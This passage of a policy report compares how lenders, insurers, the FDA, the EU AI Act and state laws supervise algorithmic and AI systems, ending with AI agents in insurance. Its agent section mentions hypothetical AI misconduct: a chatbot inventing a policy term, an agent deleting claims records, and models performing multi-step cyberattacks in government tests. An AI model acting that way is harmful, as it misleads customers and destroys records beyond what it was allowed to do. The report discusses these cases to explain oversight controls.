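If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces card balances and length of credit history, while the second produces late payments and length of credit history. A lender might instead measure from the maximum points available. If those were 70, 65, 70, 45 and 50, the largest shortfalls would be 40 points for length of credit history and 30 for late payments. Each baseline ranks a different factor first, although the score and the decision are the same.

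The difference matters to the applicant because she is 10 points short and could gain up to 20 by paying down her cards. She can't undo late payments, and a longer credit history takes years. She learns about the card balances only under the first method. If the lender listed three reasons, she would see all three factors under any of these baselines, but a real score may have dozens of inputs, and the notice lists only about four.

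A neural network has no table of points, so a lender might use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. The lender again has to choose a baseline, in this case that reference score, and the explanation may not be faithful to the network. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that lenders must give accurate reasons even if their algorithms are too complicated to understand. CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick reasons on the bureau's sample checklist that didn't reflect the real ones.

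The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. NCLC points out that they were part of a mass withdrawal that wasn't based on their merits. A lender with an opaque model must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the 2026 rule's three main changes concern other matters. But the lender no longer has official advice on how the duty applies to AI.

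The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate notice for decisions based on a consumer report. The notice names the company that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it discloses the score and the main factors that lowered it. But as NCLC stresses, the act does not require the lender to give reasons for the decision itself. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a borrower refused over her rental history also has different rights depending on how the lender got the record.

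These duties are effective only if they are enforced. NCLC cites a Federal Reserve list that places missing or faulty FCRA notices among the most common consumer-law violations of 2022, and says many courts no longer let consumers sue over them. ECOA also has a gap. A borrower who asks for a loan at 9% and accepts a counteroffer at 14% generally has no right to the list of principal reasons, although the FCRA may entitle her to a more general notice about her credit report.

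Colorado's amended AI law will go further from January 1, 2027, requiring banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused applicant all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

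### What an insurance customer learns

Insurers file far more than lenders, but they often tell the customer less. ECOA covers credit but not insurance. The FCRA applies to insurers when a consumer report leads to a higher charge, and here too, whether a charge counts as higher depends on the baseline. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a new customer's first premium can count as an "increase," but only if it exceeds what she would have paid had the insurer ignored her credit.

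Suppose the best credit score has a relativity of 0.90 and a neutral score has 1.00. A customer with a neutral score pays 11% more than one with the best score, but federal law doesn't require the insurer to notify them. Washington State law uses a stricter baseline and treats a charge as adverse if better credit would have lowered it. Many states also follow a model act, written by a national council of state insurance legislators, that requires insurers to name up to four main factors behind an adverse decision based on credit.

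None of this helps a homeowner whose premium rose because of a roof photograph. Washington State has a broader rule for car and home insurance. Since June 2024, insurers have had to explain a premium increase to any customer who asks in writing, and from June 2027 they must explain increases of 10% or more even if the customer doesn't ask.

A renewal is easier to explain than a refused loan because last year's premium is an obvious baseline. If the insurer raises its base rate by 10% and the roof's relativity from 1.00 to 1.12, a $1,000 premium becomes $1,232. The roof accounts for $120 or $132 of the $232 increase, depending on which change comes first. Either way, the homeowner learns that she can't dispute the base rate but can send a newer photograph of the roof.

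### Two European rulings on credit scores

European law gives individuals stronger rights against a scoring company. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, in a case brought by a woman who had been refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

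The court reasoned that otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation of her score, because the lender wouldn't know how it worked and the agency wouldn't have to tell her. US insurance regulators face the same problem with vendor models, but they mostly deal with it by restricting the insurer, whereas the SCHUFA ruling applies directly to the vendor.

In February 2025, the court considered what a scoring company has to explain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be.

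For the applicant in the example, such an explanation would give the card balance at which she would have passed. She could understand it without an average of other applicants, though a company could still choose the most convenient of several true answers.

Under the Austrian ruling, a company also can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. Florida's hurricane commission protects vendors' trade secrets in a similar way, but it inspects every model that seeks acceptance. Under the European rulings, somebody has to complain first. A person with one refusal letter is also unlikely to notice that a score is wrong for thousands of people like her.

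### What lending would gain and lose from filing

Filing would give lending an outside check on whole models. A regulator could test a widely used credit score once, on invented applicants, and see patterns that no individual applicant can. The regulator could also set the baseline for the reasons on notices and recompute a sample of those reasons, which would stop a lender from switching to whichever method produced the least embarrassing ones. If the duty applied to lenders as well as banks, it would reach companies that are not covered by model risk management.

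Filing would do the most harm in fraud detection. Criminals adapt within days, so a lender can't wait 60 days to change a fraud model, and publishing the model would help criminals evade it. Credit-scoring models change more slowly, and lenders already reveal the main factors in refusal notices, so a confidential filing would expose little more. Delay could still hurt borrowers, particularly those whom older scores assess poorly, if it kept a better model out of use. Small lenders would also find the paperwork harder to afford, as small vendors told the NAIC.

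A filing law would also need a legal test for the rates lenders charge. Without one, an examiner who found that a lender charged 24% to borrowers whose expected losses justified 12% would have no legal basis to act. The states also couldn't simply copy their insurance system. The McCarran-Ferguson Act protects state insurance regulation from most federal law, but federal law limits the states' control over national banks, so a federal agency would have to do much of the regulating.

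File-and-use would suit credit scores better than prior approval. Fraud models would be exempt, and small lenders would rely on the filing of the vendor whose score they use. Lenders would also have to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cutoff to produce the evidence that insurers get automatically. Suppose a lender did this for 200 people and 8% defaulted. Using the earlier figures of $6,000 lost per default and $500 earned per good account, it would lose $96,000 on 16 defaults and earn $92,000 on the other 184 accounts. The lender would lose $4,000 overall and learn whether its cutoff was in the right place.

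## Review before use: medical devices and the EU AI Act

A refund can make up for most wrong insurance prices, but not for a tumor that a neural network misses on a scan. In the United States, a company therefore needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most software that helps diagnose or treat disease. The EU's AI Act also imposes its main duties before a system is used, but it often lets the company that built the system do the checking.

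Like roof photographs, medical scans and signals such as a heartbeat have no named variables for a reviewer to question. The FDA concentrates on what a device is for and how well it does that job.

### How the FDA reviews an AI device

A manufacturer begins by stating the device's intended use, because different uses may need different evidence. For example, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram has to find them, while software that scores a spot the radiologist has already chosen has to tell cancer from harmless tissue. Success at one task is not evidence of success at the other. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what a submission for an AI device should contain. Under the draft, the manufacturer describes the inputs and outputs, the expected users and their training, how the device fits into a doctor's work, and any settings a hospital can change, such as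 the threshold for an alert. The agency has made finalizing the guidance a priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The evidence required depends on the route to market. Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is the strictest route and is for devices that could cause serious injury. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 668 came through the 510(k) route (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*).

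Lin and colleagues warn that risk can build up as each device becomes the predicate for the next. Suppose reviewers allow each new device's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, to be up to 2 percentage points below its predicate's. After five generations, a device could be 10 points below the original even though every device passed its comparison.

An accuracy test needs correct answers to compare with, which the FDA calls the reference standard. For a suspected cancer, this might be a biopsy. For many scans, it is the opinion of several radiologists, who may make the same mistakes as the neural network being tested. The FDA recommends in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) that test data generally come from hospitals or other sites that did not supply the training data.

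Harrison.ai asked the FDA to waive 510(k) review for some radiology software if the manufacturer already had a cleared device and agreed to monitor the new one after release. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argues that the US could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI helps with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. The FDA refused the request on April 1, 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring among the agency's reasons.

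The agency also had evidence that experienced manufacturers still make mistakes. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA looked at every device it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every submission on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results, and many came from manufacturers with an earlier authorization. Without a review, nobody outside the company would have seen the weak tests, though a hold doesn't prove that a device would have hurt anyone. The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice a change that made a device less safe. The FDA replied that a doctor reading a mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

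### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its network would often need a new authorization. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission. The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025 and kept the plan's three parts.

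The first part describes each planned change, including how often it will happen, whether software or a person will make it, and whether it will be the same in every hospital. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the network, testing it against fixed pass marks and informing users. The last assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The planned changes should be few, specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer might retrain the network on more data of the same kind, allow the device to accept images from another make of scanner, or improve accuracy for a group of patients within the original population. If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The tests compare each version with the original as well as the latest one, so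 small losses in performance can't add up unnoticed as they can along a chain of predicates.

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 points. The manufacturer tests the retrained network on 1,000 episodes of instability, and the network catches 893, or 89.3%. The 95% confidence interval is 1.9 points either way, so its lower end is 87.4%, above the limit of 87%. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update, revise the labeling and tell the hospitals. If the manufacturer had tested only 200 episodes and the network had caught 179 (89.5%), the interval would have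 reached down to 85.3%, and the update would have failed.

The retrained network might also turn out to recognize patients who are about to become unstable. The manufacturer cannot add that claim under the plan, because the device's stated use was to detect instability that had already begun, and the plan had no test for predictions. The manufacturer would need a new submission to add the claim, or to make a planned change but test it against a different reference standard. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face seizure of its devices or an injunction.

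An insurer that refits its model generally has to file any relativity that changes, even if the new figure is more accurate. This stricter rule makes sense because more accurate prices raise some customers' bills, and a test of average accuracy can't determine whether those increases are acceptable. A change plan for a rating model would also need to limit how far any one premium could move.

Retraining can also change individual patients' diagnoses. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun old patient data through the updated model and report meaningful differences. This would be a medical version of the insurer's dislocation analysis, but the guidance does not require it.

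### What outsiders can learn about authorized devices

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

The agency publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices, but many leave out basic facts. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for the 691 devices and found no study design in 323 (46.7%) and no sample size in 368 (53.3%). Only 166 summaries gave the device's sensitivity, and 60 reported a test for bias, such as separate results by sex or age. Six of the 368 summaries that named a study design reported randomized trials. Among the 305 that explained when the data were collected, 252 relied entirely on existing records.

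Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 30 of 300 patients had the disease and the device detected 27 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%.

The FDA may have seen much more than it published, so these figures measure only what a doctor or patient can find out. The share of devices with test data online rose from 1.6% before 2021 to 28.4% afterward, but the share of summaries with results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

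In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that the devices improve patients' health, but could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect result, and only three measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that the summaries left out. Some devices may also not need a trial that measures patient outcomes. Accuracy may be the right test for software that measures the size of a heart chamber, but the argument for relying on it is weaker when software influences whom doctors treat.

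Recalls provide some evidence about whether missing studies matter. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices without a clinical performance study (17 of 218) and 2.6% among those with one (13 of 505). But the rate was also higher for devices that combined software with hardware than for software alone (12.1% compared with 2.1%), and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

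After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% risk with one. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely, so the adjusted results don't establish that a missing study makes a recall more likely.

A lack of recalls or injury reports is also weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who follows a wrong result may never learn that the software caused the mistake.

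### Tested performance or an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should likewise judge AI by whether careful tests show that it works, because convincing medical theories have often been wrong.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, supports his view. More than half of US hospitals used this software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it had not gone through FDA clearance at the time. An independent evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A good explanation of each alert would not have revealed the patients the model missed.

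However, a test can have the same fault as the training data. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The models predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals had given those patients especially intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthma patients died with that care, but 20% would have died without it, compared with 10% of other patients. A test on new records from the same hospitals would confirm the 5%. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send home the patients who most needed to stay. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read what the models had learned.

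A trial that used the model to choose treatments might also have exposed the fault, but only after harming patients. Pricing models are less vulnerable to this problem because a house's premium doesn't affect whether its roof leaks.

London is right that good test results should count for more than a good explanation when a regulator decides whether to authorize a device. But his argument depends on good tests, and the public record rarely contains one that measured patients' health. Being able to read a model can also help people decide which tests to run. If the model predicts lower risk for patients with asthma, for example, the obvious next step is to check how those patients were treated.

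### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats a system as high-risk in two situations. One is when the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. The other is when its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

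A life insurer that builds a network to price its own policies is both the "provider" (the developer of the system) and the "deployer" (its user). As the provider, it must write technical documentation covering the system's purpose, design, training data, tests and known limits, and keep it for ten years. The system must log events automatically, and the insurer must keep the logs for at least six months. That is short for a policy that may last twenty years, although financial rules may require longer. The insurer must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

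The insurer then carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For most uses on the list, including insurance and credit, the provider does this check itself and signs a declaration. It registers the system in an EU database, most of which the public can read. As the deployer, a life or health insurer must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and report the results to the authorities. For a medical device that already needs outside assessment, an independent organization called a notified body also checks that it meets the AI requirements.

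Letting companies assess themselves is quick, and it spares regulators from reading thousands of files about systems that may be harmless. Authorities can demand the documentation later, along with the training data and, if other checks are not enough, the source code. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the FDA's experience with radiology software suggests that manufacturers submit inadequate tests even when they expect an outside review, and companies that expect none are unlikely to do better.

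The AI Act also has a version of a change control plan. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The company that wants to change a life insurer's network would therefore also approve the plan for those changes.

A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on a system from the list and significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant rejected by a life insurer could use this right, but a patient whose scan a neural network misreads generally could not, because the right doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only as part of a product.

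### Who is covered, and when

Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list. EU insurance law also generally prevents member states from requiring insurers to file their premiums routinely or get them approved. A European home insurer could therefore score roofs with a network without filing it or meeting the high-risk duties, although data protection law would still apply. The AI Act covers life and health insurance because of the danger of financial exclusion and discrimination, according to its preamble. That concern applies to home insurance too, since a family that can't insure a house may not get a mortgage.

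The main high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses on the list, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the deadline generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterward, which gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the model.

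| | US insurance filing | FDA device review | EU AI Act, uses on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | State regulator, sometimes with a report from the NAIC's team | FDA | Usually the provider itself; authorities may check later |
| When | Before or after use, depending on the state | Before sale | Before sale or first use |
| What the reviewer sees | Rating plan, model documents and tests; often less about vendor models | Intended use, device description, tests, labeling and any change plan | The provider has everything; authorities see the documentation on request |
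| What is public | Open parts of the filing, sometimes the whole rating plan | Labeling and usually a summary of the evidence | Database entry with the purpose, a short description and instructions for use |
| What triggers new review | A change to the filed prices or rules | A new intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorized plan covers it | A substantial modification, unless the provider planned it in the original assessment |

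The EU database may be more useful to outsiders than its short entries suggest. Providers of most systems on the list must include the instructions for use when they register, and those instructions must state the system's tested accuracy. From December 2027, a customer may be able to look up how accurate a life insurer's new network was in tests. Many FDA summaries of devices that detect cancer or strokes don't report test accuracy.

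## Supervising generative systems and agents

A life insurer can state one accuracy figure for a network that does one job. It is much harder to do this for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because an insurer may use the same model to summarize medical records, answer customers and draft letters refusing claims. An agent uses such a model to work through a series of steps and can act on other systems, for example by looking up a policy and then issuing a payment.

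Insurers have begun to use both generative systems and agents. The NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026) records an August talk by Jim DeMarco of Microsoft, who said the first claim handled entirely by AI was for a stolen bicycle in Britain in 2023 and took two seconds. In 2026 a small insurer in Spain sold a policy entirely through ChatGPT.

### Why a language model doesn't fit a rate filing

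A rate filing describes a fixed calculation on a fixed list of inputs, whereas a language model accepts any text the customer chooses to send. A message of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 possible versions. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to list.

A language model can also give different outputs for the same input, because it calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a claims assistant recommends paying a typical small claim in 90% of its runs and refers it to an adjuster in the other 10%. The insurer files ten such claims as sample records, all marked "pay." An examiner who ran each claim once would have only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of matching all ten records, even though nothing had changed. The insurer could make the model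 always pick the most likely token, but small rounding differences between computers might still change some answers.

The examiner would do better to check how often the system recommends paying a given claim. If the true rate is 90%, 1,000 runs on that claim would usually produce between 881 and 919 recommendations to pay, so a count of 850 would be good evidence that the system had changed.

A change may well come from outside the insurer, because insurers typically rent a language model over the internet and the developer can update or retire it. A roof-score vendor, by contrast, can freeze its network and store a copy for examiners.

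An insurer can also change the system without changing the model. The system's output depends on the prompt (the standing instructions the insurer writes), the documents it retrieves, information saved from earlier tasks, its tools and its permissions. Replacing "pay small claims promptly" with "question every small claim" in the prompt could change thousands of decisions. The model's weights would stay the same, so their cryptographic hash would still match the one on file.

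### Approving a model is not approving its use

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specializes in insurers, made this argument to state regulators on August 13, 2026. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains the minutes. His main example came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models. AISI had models attempt multi-step cyberattacks and raised the limit on the text they could process and generate from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Performance rose by as much as 59%, with no retraining and no special expertise. A gain of that size would take a model from an average of 10 completed attack steps to about 16.

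A larger budget might help an agent that handles claims much less than one that carries out cyberattacks, where it can retry failed steps. But whatever the effect of budget, a model's permissions change the harm it can do. A model that can only read claims files can mislead an adjuster, while the same model with permission to issue payments can lose the company money before anyone reads what it wrote.

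Imsirovic also cited AISI's work with the Bank of England on more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. Most of these did medium-stakes work such as editing files, but finance was an exception. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover agent tools in general. Imsirovic said insurers' agents are mostly in early pilots, and most of the deployments he sees are in lower-stakes roles such as answering common questions.

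An agent's mistakes can build on each other, which is one reason for caution. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and nobody corrects it, it completes a 20-step task without error only 67% of the time (0.98^20).

For an agent, Imsirovic would look for evidence that the insurer has tested its permissions, logs its actions well enough to reconstruct them, and can stop it and return to a safe state. A person also needs the authority to override it. The strength of these controls should depend on the importance of the decision, how much the system can do alone, how well the insurer can explain its results, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on a vendor. An agent that makes narrow, routine changes to policies may therefore need less supervision than a simpler pricing model.

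When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. That safeguard is weak unless the human has enough information, time and authority to disagree. An adjuster who checks 240 AI summaries in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. An insurer could test whether that is enough by planting errors. If it altered 50 summaries and adjusters caught 20, the catch rate would be 40%, which a regulator could compare with another company's.

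Human review can also make decisions worse. Michael Yaworsky of Florida described a health insurer whose nearly fully automated claims process was more accurate than its usual one. Most people he had talked to about such cases still preferred substantial human involvement, even if it produced worse results.

Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada asked whether insurers distinguish mistakes they can correct from those they can't. An employee can give a customer the right information after a chatbot invents a policy term, but the company may not recover if an agent deletes its claims records to free storage space. Imsirovic replied that companies with longer experience of AI tend to have better controls and that he worries more about newcomers.

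### Examining the company

Regulators have so far responded by examining how an insurer manages its AI, much as bank examiners review a bank's own validation of its models. Their approach starts from the NAIC's *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, from December 2023, which state insurance departments can issue under their own names. About half had done so by 2025. Under the bulletin, decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the laws on rates, unfair trade practices and claims settlement. Regulators expect each insurer to have a written program covering governance, internal controls and vendors, with stricter controls where consumers face more risk. The bulletin also lists what a regulator may request in an examination.

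The NAIC then developed a questionnaire to help states check these programs. In the summer of 2026, it renamed the questionnaire from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. States may use it when they examine an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers. Version 5.0, which the working group took up on August 31, has four exhibits.

Exhibit A measures how much AI the insurer uses. For each part of the business, such as marketing, underwriting or claims, the insurer counts its AI systems and recent additions. It then counts the models that directly affect consumers and those with a material effect on its finances, with separate counts for GLMs, generative or agentic models, and all other models. The regulator can also request a list of models with the insurer's rating of each one's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls.

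Exhibit B covers governance. The insurer provides its written program, explains the board's role and describes how it tests its own and its vendors' systems. It also reports how it assesses the autonomy and reversibility of its systems, and whether it cut staff when it introduced them. In the checklist version, the insurer gives the document and page number for each policy, so an examiner can check that the policy exists.

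Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model, covering its version, purpose, limitations, last test and any regulatory action over its use. The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk." Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, from aerial images and crime statistics to voice analysis, and the insurer reports how each model uses them and who supplied them.

The supplement would reveal when an insurer doesn't know what AI it has. It is less suited to agents because Exhibit C has a line for the model's version but none for the prompt, tools, permissions or log of actions. If an insurer answered all 15 questions accurately and gave an agent permission to issue payments the next day, most of its answers would still be accurate.

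Its definition of consumer impact has a gap too. A model directly affects consumers if it makes a decision or suggests one to a person, but one that only provides information "supports" the decision and need not count as having a direct effect. A language model that summarizes medical records for an underwriter could fall into this second group, even though an applicant could lose coverage because the summary left out a normal test result. Imsirovic used the same kind of task as an example of AI output that needs meaningful review.

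### The pilot and the argument over GLMs

Twelve states began testing the questionnaire in March 2026 in a pilot that was due to run through September: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that regulators had expected ten insurers to take part. According to Alston & Bird, states selected the insurers by market share, line of business and likely reliance on AI.

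According to the NAIC's summary of the August meeting, states used the questionnaire in examinations, financial analyses and more general inquiries. This variety helped them learn how the form works in different settings but makes the answers harder to compare. The NAIC (2026) noted in materials for a July meeting that some states had not yet sent any questions because they were waiting for scheduled examinations.

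The lessons published by the end of August are more about the form than about insurers' AI. Companies had trouble with the definitions, particularly that of "material financial impact," and with the difference between an AI system and an AI model. Version 5.0 revised these definitions and added one for agentic AI. The NAIC did not publish how many systems insurers reported or how often examiners found a problem, which would have been better evidence of whether the supplement works.

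The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) sent detailed objections in July. It wanted the NAIC to specify which questions belong in each kind of examination, let companies give several states the same answers, and strengthen the wording on confidentiality. It also wanted the NAIC to remove Exhibit D, which it considered burdensome and of little use. In comments on an earlier version, published by the NAIC, it had suggested that a privacy working group might be a better place for those questions.

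The NAIC accepted some of this. Version 5.0 lets regulators accept answers that a company has already given another state. Its list of business areas omits legal compliance and services for insurance agents, which ACLI had wanted removed or narrowed, but the document still includes Exhibit D.

ACLI's broadest objection was to counting ordinary statistical models as AI. It proposed excluding GLMs and generalized additive models because they are transparent and regulators already understand them. Version 5.0 instead describes GLMs as a machine learning technique that can cause unfair discrimination and needs effective governance, so a GLM used to price ordinary car insurance counts as AI. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the change as a broadening of the pilot.

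The case for excluding GLMs is strong for a pricing model that a state has already reviewed, but much weaker for one that flags claims for possible fraud, because rate laws don't require insurers to file that model. ACLI also cited an analysis by the European insurance authority that, by ACLI's account, found that the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices, not from their structure. But the supplement examines governance, so that finding supports including GLMs at least as much as excluding them. Separate columns in Exhibit A are a reasonable compromise, since they let a regulator see how many GLMs a company uses without having to ask more about them.

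PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes a plan for two more rounds of public comment before regulators considered version 7.0 at the fall meeting. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) lists the meeting for November 14 to 17 in Dallas. It is unclear whether the members adopted the supplement there.

### Europe, California and Connecticut

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* in August 2025. It covers AI in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, including AI used to price car and home insurance. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance rules apply to AI and, like the NAIC's bulletin, adds no new law. Its expectations depend on the risk of each use and cover fairness, data, record-keeping, explanations,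 human oversight, accuracy and security.

The opinion is useful for systems that nobody can fully explain, because an insurer can compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. But it lacks a standard set of questions like the NAIC's exhibits, so supervisors in two countries could examine the same insurer quite differently.

California took part in the NAIC's pilot and is still gathering information. In November 2026 its insurance department announced a survey on how insurers use and govern AI, what vendors supply and how AI affects insurers' operations. According to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026), answers are due on December 30, and the department will use them to decide whether more safeguards or guidance are needed. Consumers and researchers can comment at a public workshop scheduled for December 15. Outsiders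 could also comment on the questionnaire in the NAIC's pilot, but insurers' answers to it are confidential.

Connecticut has gone further than a survey. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on December 4 that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized AI actions. An examiner can test that directly by having an agent in a copy of the claims system attempt a payment above its limit, then checking whether the payment is stopped and how long that takes.

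### Laws for the companies that build the models

Examining insurers one at a time can miss a weakness they share. If forty insurers rent the same language model, each sees only its own dependence on the model, and a faulty update could affect all forty on the same day. The NAIC's planned vendor registry would cover only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable models directly, even though President Trump warned them against regulating AI.

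California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the most serious risks from their models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* by the news site The Paypers (2026). The office that oversees the law is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's insurers.

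Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. Governor JB Pritzker was also setting up a group to consider further rules, according to *Illinois Governor Creates Cabinet to Explore AI Regulation* (Szalinski, 2026).

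These laws resemble insurance filing in that a company must put its methods in writing and can face penalties if it doesn't follow the law. The resemblance is limited:

| | Insurance rate filing | NAIC supplement | Frontier-developer laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Rating plan, model documents and tests | AI inventory, governance documents, details of high-risk models and data | Safety framework and incident reports; audits in Illinois |
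| Standard | Rates not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | Existing insurance law | Largely the developer's own framework |
| Evidence from use | Claims on every group of policies | The insurer's monitoring and complaints | Reported incidents |
| Approval before use | In some states | No | No |
| Open to the public | Often much of the filing | No | The framework |

The most important difference is that a reviewer can check the numbers in a rate filing against insurance claims. A developer might promise not to release a model that gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon, but an auditor can't tell from that word whether a score of 40% on a test is too high. Unless the developer's framework sets a number, the auditor can check only whether the developer ran the tests it promised and followed its own rule.

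Later outcomes don't fill the gap, because the worst ones are rare. Suppose developers release 100 models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 3% chance of one, the chance of getting through all 100 safely would have been about 5% (0.97^100). The record would not rule out a risk that almost everyone would consider unacceptable. Florida's hurricane commission also deals with rare events, but its experts can compare the winds and damage a hurricane model predicts with those of past storms.

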